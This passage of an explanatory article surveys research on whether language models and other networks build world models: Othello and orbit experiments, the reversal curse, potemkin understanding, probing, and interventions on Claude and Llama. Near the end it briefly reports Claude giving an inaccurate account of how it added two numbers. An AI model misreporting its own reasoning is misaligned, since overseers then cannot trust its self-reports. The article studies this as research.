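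The test measures whether a network tends to use the true state when it learns something new, so a network that has learned the state can still score low. For example, it could track the walker's position perfectly but predict a made-up label from something else, such as the last step.

### Enough of the board to make a legal move

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board and flipping any of the opponent's tiles they trap. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. The transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. When the researchers gave boards made-up labels, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer of the same design with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning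 the game had not helped.

Knowing Othello helped a good deal with less arbitrary tasks. After further training to report which colour had more tiles on the board, the network that knew Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one trained from scratch. When the task was to report whether black had more tiles in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. So the first network had learned something about the board that carried over to new tasks, even though it didn't reliably treat two sequences of moves that led to the same board as equivalent.

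The need to pick the next move seems to have shaped what the transformer learned. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors, but a wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The results with the made-up labels were similar: the transformer scored 0.63 at telling boards apart when their legal moves differed, but 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. Other researchers have read board positions off the internal activity of Othello networks. That doesn't contradict these results, because a network can contain information that it makes little use of when it learns a new task.

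### Planets without gravity

The best-known part of the study concerns planets. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which predicts their positions very well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's laws also apply to tides and falling apples, about which ellipses are no help. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits would get as far as Newton.

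They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote the positions of the planets as 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in positions that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. A high $R^2$ is easy to reach here because planets don't move far between observations. Going by the study's error figures, repeating a planet's last position would account for about 99.8% of the variation around the average position in its orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's, so it had learned a lot about orbits.

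Next the researchers fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. They gave it forces from 9,000 systems, plus two known values from each of the 1,000 systems they would test it on. To summarise its predictions they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, including

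$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

None of the laws was anything like Newton's. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the network "extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample". All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so it is more likely that its predictions followed no simple formula and the program fit different accidental patterns each time.

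Nobody could work out the force on a planet from its positions alone, because its path depends on the mass of its sun but hardly at all on its own mass. This is another reason the task may seem unfair, but the two known values from each test system reduce the problem, since only the distance varies within a system. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. The resulting formula was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is simpler but still wrong.

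### What it took to get Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the original study's training setup. One problem was that the study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so at first it has no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues used a probe to read positions from the trained network's lists, $R^2$ was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network needs accurate positions to calculate a force that depends on distance. This one predicted positions so well, though, that it may have held them in a more complex form that the probe missed.

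On a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

According to this formula, if the number of bins doubles, the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Finer bins make positions more precise, but the network has to learn how more bins fit together.

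Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but small errors then build up as the network predicts from its own predictions, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues greatly reduced this buildup by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong positions.

The resulting network learned ellipses. When it could see 100 past positions, a probe could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse off its activity almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. For the force it was about 0.9. The researchers then restricted the network to two past positions. For short time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's mechanics gives

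$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\vec a$ is its acceleration, the force per unit of mass. The first two terms on the right carry the planet on in a straight line at the same speed, and gravity supplies the rest. A network that sees only two positions has too little to trace out an ellipse, so its best option is to work out the acceleration. The $R^2$ for the force rose to 0.999, and for the ellipse it fell to about 0.9.

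The earlier failure therefore came from a particular training set-up, and doesn't show that prediction can never lead to a physical law. But the follow-up gives little support to Sutskever's claim that more accurate prediction brings a more detailed representation of what lies behind the data. The network given 100 past positions predicted more accurately than the one given two, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy thus favoured a Keplerian model, and the researchers had to give the network fewer past positions to get a Newtonian one.

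Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier. The sun in their simulations always has the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. In the original study the sun's mass varied, so two positions aren't enough to determine the next one. Their probes showed that the force can be read from the network's activity, but not that the network would need little help with a new task about forces.

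### Physics the models have read about

Language models are trained on many descriptions of gravity, so they don't have to infer it from orbits. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a version of the force task. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor.

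The prompt contained enough data for the models to do better. If the force follows an inverse-square law, multiplying each known value by the square of the distance should give the same number. Vafa and colleagues print the prompt, and its first two known values give 0.02118 and 0.02119. However, the prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force, and writing out 450 numbers by hand encourages shortcuts. The experiment shows that these models didn't apply Newton's law without a cue, but it is weaker evidence that they were unable to apply it.

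Newer models have trouble when the physics is unfamiliar. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes invented worlds whose rules a model has to work out from observations. In "Decay World", a spring, a cup of hot liquid, a spinning top and an orbit all run down at one shared rate. None of 15 trials passed the whole test. All 60 predictions went in the right direction, but 23 gave a ratio that follows only from ordinary physics, usually because the model had assumed that energy was what decayed. (In our world, a spring with a quarter of the energy swings half as far.)

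The model has failed to learn the new world, but this failure, like the answer of 100 °C for the pressure cooker, is also a sign that it has learned a real relation.

### Facts that work in one direction

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked for Pfeiffer's son, it couldn't name Cruise. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports this example and a test of the same kind on 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the names of the parents it had identified, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success.

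Some of this gap could have other causes. Pages about Cruise far outnumber pages about his mother, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals. To avoid these problems, the researchers made up facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 of them, each in 30 wordings. The description always came before the name. The model could then produce the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When it was trained on facts that put the name first, it succeeded 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and never in reverse. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it showed no sign of having learned the reversed fact.

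A model can easily reverse "A is B" when the sentence is in its prompt, so its trouble reversing sentences it was trained on comes from what training changes, not from an inability to make the inference. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but nothing in that step requires the network to predict A from B. Similarly, a model that learned the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres from one sentence might be unable to say at what height water boils at 90 °C. A model that worked out both answers from the relation between height, pressure and boiling point wouldn't have this problem.

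People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect this stark. We also need to be careful about what counts as a reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, Rex is a dog, but "Rex" isn't the right answer every time someone mentions a dog.

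Changing the training helps models reverse facts. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Meta's Llama, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved reversals. They also explain that more data won't solve the problem by itself, because most facts are rare and even the whole internet will state many of them in only one order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised the reversal score of a model with a billion weights from near zero to 50% by changing only its training data.

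But a model that passes the reversal test may not have learned the fact in the way the test was meant to detect. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on facts about fictional celebrities. With ordinary next-token training, it scored near zero on reversals. When they hid parts of each sentence and trained the model to restore them, it scored 45.0%, and BERT, which learns by filling in blanks, scored 86.4%. Both scores fell to zero if training never required the model to fill in the name that came first in the sentence.

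They then looked at the models' activity. If a model stored one fact that it could approach from either side, a statement and its reverse should produce activity that is related in some special way. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. Training seemed to have added a second entry for the reverse direction. The probe could have missed a more complicated link, and these are small models, so the result doesn't establish how the leading models of 2026 store facts. Still, it shows why correct answers in both directions are weak evidence that a model stores a single fact, since the model might have read both sentences.

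### Defining a concept and using it

A person who can explain that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because of regularities like this. Someone who thinks the pattern is five, eight, five will define a haiku incorrectly and also write haikus with the wrong number of syllables. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out.

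Let an interpretation be a function $f$ that marks every string relevant to a concept as valid or invalid, let $f^*$ be the correct one, and let $\mathcal F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

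The inference holds only if $f$ is one of the interpretations that people have. A language model that misunderstood a concept in a way no person does could pass the keystone questions and fail elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

To find out how common this is, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The researchers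 doubled the judging rate so that 1 would mean guessing, so the models actually misjudged about 27.5% of the examples.

In a separate check, a model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and then had to classify it in a new conversation. The results for four of the models, with the doubled figures halved again, were:

| | Misjudged examples | Failed to produce | Failed to edit | Contradicted own example |
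|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, almost never contradicted itself, and OpenAI's o3-mini rarely did (1.5%). So even in early 2025, not all language models had this inconsistency. But R1 was hardly better than the others at judging examples and was worse at editing them. It may have had consistent misconceptions, and it may also have disagreed with the people who labelled the harder cases, some of which were Reddit posts that experts had checked for signs of psychological bias.

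The study's weak point is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. Many students can define iambic pentameter but can't write a line of it. The researchers accept that a correct definition alone may be too easy a test of understanding, but when they also required several correct judgements, performance on further examples improved only modestly.

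Even without the comparison to people, the results are a reason to give little weight to a model's definitions, because the model could easily reproduce them from stored text.

### Piecing together scattered facts

The studies so far suggest that models are worse at carrying knowledge over than their answers imply. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found evidence of the opposite. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements such as "The geodesic distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km". City 50337 was Paris, but no statement named it, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away. One distance places the city on a large circle, and distances from several cities in different directions narrow it down to a small area. The training data as a whole therefore determined the answer, although no single document did.

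The researchers did this for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each. When asked directly which city a number stood for, the fine-tuned models named it correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. So the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and doing the geometry when asked.

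Stored sentences can't explain this, because nobody had written that people in City 50337 eat croissants, and there was no human opinion about City 50337 to imitate. The model must have connected the new label to something it had already learned about Paris, including roughly where Paris is. The known cities tie the unknown name to places the model can already tell apart, as the harbour did for the three towns on a road.

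Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as adding 14, could often write the function as a line of code. In another task, models saw individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The fine-tuned models weren't very accurate about the coin's bias, but those trained on the 80% coin did give 80% a higher probability. The researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

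The models could also invert the functions, giving the input for a stated output, although they were trained only on the forward direction. This seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a model has already learned to invert simple functions in earlier training, and can apply that skill once it has identified the function. The link between Uriah Hawthorne and "Abyssal Melodies" is arbitrary, so a model can't use an existing skill to recover it. If this is right, new information carries over well when it connects to something the model has already learned in depth, and badly when it is an isolated fact.

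The ability was unreliable. Models struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition, and when the training data mixed two unnamed functions, they did better than chance but still poorly. The researchers also built each dataset around the hidden fact, whereas ordinary training text mixes clues with a lot of irrelevant material. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, which suggests that the ability grows as models improve, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

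Later experiments have found that models can generalise broadly from narrow training, though not always soundly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes work by Jan Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could report that the code it writes is insecure. In another of their experiments, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave more generally as if it came from the 19th century. Old bird names are good evidence of when a text was written, but a model that generalises from them like this will give worse answers about the present.

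## Looking inside the model for the facts

Most of the tests so far have relied on a model's outputs, but very different internal processes can produce the same output. The activity inside the network may show which process produced it.

Suppose a model gives 90 °C as the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres, and a probe can read the air pressure from the model's activity. The answer might still come from a memorised table of boiling points by height, so researchers also use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's activity. Here they would keep the question the same but replace the activity that represents 70 kPa with the activity that represents 170 kPa. A model that works from pressure should now output about 115 °C, while one that uses the table should still output 90 °C. The test is convincing only if the answer changes to the one the researchers predicted, because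 gibberish would suggest only that the edit had broken something.

Showing that a language model has a world model requires demanding evidence. Researchers must be able to read a fact from the model's internal activity, and changing the fact there must change the model's answer to match.

### A board game without a board

The best-known experiment to meet this standard uses Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens, one for each square where a player had placed a tile. The training data didn't include the rules, which squares were neighbours, or the fact that there was a board. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move in a new game was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

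Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but the researchers checked for memorisation anyway. Every game opens with one of four moves, so they trained another network only on games that open with three of them, then tested it on games that open with the fourth. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, so it hadn't simply stored the move lists.

Next they trained probes to read the board from Othello-GPT's activity, classifying each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted parts of the activity, had an error rate of 20.4% at best, not much better than the 26.7% they achieved on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board, but still had an error rate of about 25% on the random network. Training had therefore made the board much easier to read, although nobody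 had shown the network a board.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the information. They chose a square, say one with a white tile, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified the tile as black. They had to repeat the edit over several layers, because later layers partly restored the old board from activity the edit hadn't changed. Then they let the network finish and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

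If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's ten most probable moves and counted one error for each illegal move among them and one for each legal move left out. Without an edit to the network's activity, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the new board. With the edit, they averaged 0.12. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so a wrong list has at least two errors, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the lists were entirely right.

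The researchers also made edits that produced boards no legal game could reach. On these boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is especially good evidence because memorizing which moves follow which move lists would not help on a board that no move list leads to.

The result depends on the training data. Another network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misread 9.4% of squares, or about six per board. This fits the compression test described earlier, in which a network trained on championship games did far worse than one trained on artificial games.

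### Mine and yours

Only the stronger probe could read the board, which was a problem because a probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computation itself. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify tiles as black or white, while Othello-GPT represents each tile as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent.

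The difference matters because of what a linear probe can compute. Let $m$ be 1 if a tile belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The tile's colour $c$, 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times s.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $s$ equals their product in all four cases. So even if the activity encodes both who owns each tile and whose turn it is, a linear probe can't compute the colours from them. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to output "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. This encoding also suits the game, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it is stated in terms of "my" and "your" tiles.

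The new code made editing much simpler. To change a tile's owner, the researchers added one fixed pattern to the activity at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the pattern for "empty" erased a tile, with an average of 0.02 errors.

If the researchers had stopped at the linear probes for black and white, they might have concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a fact, since the network may represent it in a form nobody has thought to look for.

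### What a probe can learn by itself

A successful probe can mislead too. Suppose a network's activity contained only a scrambled copy of the move list. A powerful enough probe, trained on enough games, could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from the list. The probe, rather than the network, would then have the world model. The comparison with a random network guards against this to some extent, because random weights also pass on information about the moves, and the same kind of probe did badly on the random network.

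John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their example was probes for grammar, such as one that labels each word in a text as a noun, verb or adjective. The network's activity for "walk" usually reveals which word it is, so the probe can memorise that "walk" is a verb even if the network has no information about grammar.

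To measure how much a probe can memorise, researchers give each word a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might become an adjective, "river" a verb and "green" a noun. They then train a second probe of the same design on these labels, which is the control task. The network had no reason to learn the made-up labels, so if the second probe does well, it has probably memorised them. The probe's selectivity is

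$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose one probe gets 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, while a simpler probe gets 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 26 points rather than 5, so its result is better evidence that the network represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were generally more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe found the fact in the network or learned it from the training labels, so low selectivity doesn't show that the fact is missing.

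The check also has problems. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but it always has the same label in the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a different kind of task from the real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method got about 94% on real grammatical labels and 74% on random ones. It looked like the worst method in the study by selectivity, although another test had suggested the opposite. The random labels may be easy to learn because the network's activity identifies each word so clearly, in which case the probe is only partly responsible for a high score on the control task.

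A control is more useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activity copied from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Activity from early in the reasoning helps more often, so a probe might succeed just by detecting that position. The researchers shuffled the labels among pieces of activity from the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat their controls, by an average of about 0.27 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

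### Places and dates

These precautions matter for language models, where nobody can list every fact that the activity might carry. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for two kinds in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran names through Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion weights, and recorded the activity at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude, or for a date:

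$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

Each row of $A$ is the activity for one name, $Y$ holds the true coordinates or dates, and $W$ holds the probe's weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit accidental details of the names it was trained on.

The probes could read out the latitude and longitude of cities and the dates of historical events. So a network trained on text can learn something like a map and a timeline, in a form that a weighted sum can recover. But roughly correct locations don't show that the map is detailed. If the network's activity encoded only which country a city is in, a probe could still place Lyon near the middle of France, a couple of hundred kilometres from its true position. That error is small on a world map, but too large for finding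 the way from Lyon to Grenoble.

Reading coordinates from a model also doesn't show that the model uses them. It might answer "Is Lyon north of Marseille?" from a memorized sentence about the two cities. To test this, researchers would have to change Lyon's coordinates inside the model and see whether the answer changed.

### Swapping Texas for California

Researchers at Anthropic tried this kind of intervention on a simple geography question. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from a similar sentence.

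It is hard to find where a language model represents Texas because single neurons, the network's basic units, usually take part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore built a replacement network that roughly reproduces the model's activity using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many have a recognisable meaning. One, for example, responds to text about Texas. The researchers traced how these features influenced one another and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer.

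The researchers had traced the path in the replacement network, so they tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features that favour naming a capital made it output words that weren't names of capitals. The researchers then asked the same question about Oakland to find the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas question and replaced the Texas features with the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

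A direct link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the question still mentioned Dallas. But Lindsey and colleagues did find such a link alongside the two-step route, so even in this clear example, the answer "Austin" came partly from a shortcut.

The researchers also selected this case from their successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some reassurance in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they report much the same route in a different company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They worked with the model's own neurons rather than a replacement network. For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and sorted the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model give the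 capitals of other states, but no change they tried to the strength of the "state" group altered the top answer.

When researchers pick 23 neurons by hand, their expectations can influence the explanation they find. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and had language models write the descriptions. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict a group's behaviour. Automatic descriptions of what activates a group did about as well as human ones, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. Automatic descriptions of a group's effect on the output did better than human ones, at 0.81 against 0.65.

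### One edit, several answers

Anthropic's researchers later tested such swaps on a larger scale, with three Claude models from 2025. They looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, using a method described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word either immediately or later. They could then measure how strongly any word's pattern was present.

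One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, a swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

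Swapping the animals might change the answer only because the pattern for "ant" contains a little of the pattern for "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, at different depths in the network. If this explanation were right, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number of legs.

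A wider test comes closer to what people usually mean by a model of the world. The researchers swapped France for China in several prompts, such as ones about the country's capital, language and continent. The same edit changed all the answers correctly, which shouldn't happen if each prompt relied on its own stored phrase. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Most failures came where the original pattern was weak, so the model may have held the concept in some other form in those cases.

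The same study gives an example of a fact that researchers can read inside a model but that the model doesn't use for a particular task. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish, even though the pattern for "Spanish" had been just as readable during that task.

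The model must have been tracking the language, since it continued in Spanish. It seems to hold the same fact in more than one form and to use different forms for different tasks. A model could therefore continue a passage correctly but answer a question about it wrongly, or the other way round.

Even within a single task, much of what a probe picks up may have little effect on the model's answer. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe for the hidden middle step by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied it. They split the probe into a part made up of word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping them changed the answer as predicted on 61% of the questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented it from reactivating the word patterns.

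### Many small rules

Finding a fact inside a model doesn't reveal how the model got it. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another group worked only with the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately.

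The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The prediction would not have changed this way if the model were recalling a stored sentence about the journal.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic mainly with a "bag of heuristics". In their account, individual neurons respond to simple patterns in a problem and favour the matching results. One neuron, for example, favours results between 4 and 6. No single neuron has to be precise, because the model gets the right answer when enough of them favour it. Such a model has neither memorised each sum nor learned one general procedure for addition.

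Othello-GPT may track its board in a similar way. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. The rules are roughly of the form "if a player has just moved here and the squares next to it are occupied, this piece has changed color".

Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of shortcuts. If the network always computed the board before the moves, the complete board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appeared first. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to find the moves without the whole board. Edits in the second half of the game still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was using the board to some extent.

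These findings don't count against the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model, because the network has an internal state that tracks the board and its predictions depend on that state, even if it computes the state with a patchwork of rules. But such a patchwork is likely to have gaps, and errors will cluster where no rule applies or where several conflict. Someone who relies on a model's arithmetic or geography needs to know where those gaps are, and a successful edit in one place doesn't rule out gaps elsewhere.

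### Three kinds of understanding, or none

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who also worked on the analysis of the Manhattan taxi network, use findings like these to break understanding into three kinds. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they distinguish:

- Conceptual understanding, in which a model has a feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear.
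- State-of-the-world understanding, in which it has learned how things happen to be connected, such as which city is the capital of Texas, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding, in which it no longer relies on a collection of memorised facts because it has found a mechanism that connects them.

Interventions give good evidence of conceptual understanding. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" found with an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each request. The Texas swap and the edits to the Othello board support state-of-the-world understanding, though only for the facts the researchers edited.

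The evidence for principled understanding is weaker. In the boiling example, a model would have this understanding if it used the relation between pressure and boiling point instead of separate figures. Claude's rule for 6 plus 9 comes closer to this because it connects sums in many settings, but Claude adds using rough estimates and memorised digits, which are not a principle of addition. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models often run several mechanisms in parallel, and regard this as a major difference from human understanding.

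Elan Barenholtz, a computational psychologist, is much more sceptical in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* (December 2026). The essay's introduction states that a language model "stores no facts, no model of the world" and produces one word at a time, feeding each back to get the next. Barenholtz thinks the brain works similarly. He knows about the probes for Othello boards, places and dates, and he questions the assumption behind world models in general. If the incoming information is enough to reconstruct the world, he asks, why not use it to guide behaviour directly, without first building a stand-in for the world?

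Editing experiments give strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict legal moves. The experiments were needed because the move list already contains everything required to find the legal moves, so a readable board might be a by-product that plays no part in choosing them. Li and colleagues left the move list alone and changed only the activity for one square, and the predictions followed the edited board. A network that went directly from past moves to the next one wouldn't respond this way.

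A language model can compute a lot before it outputs each token. Claude's activity represented Texas before the model produced any of its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues often found features for the final word of the second line before the model began that line. In 25 poems, they added features for a different final word at that point, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, usually changing the rest of the line to fit.

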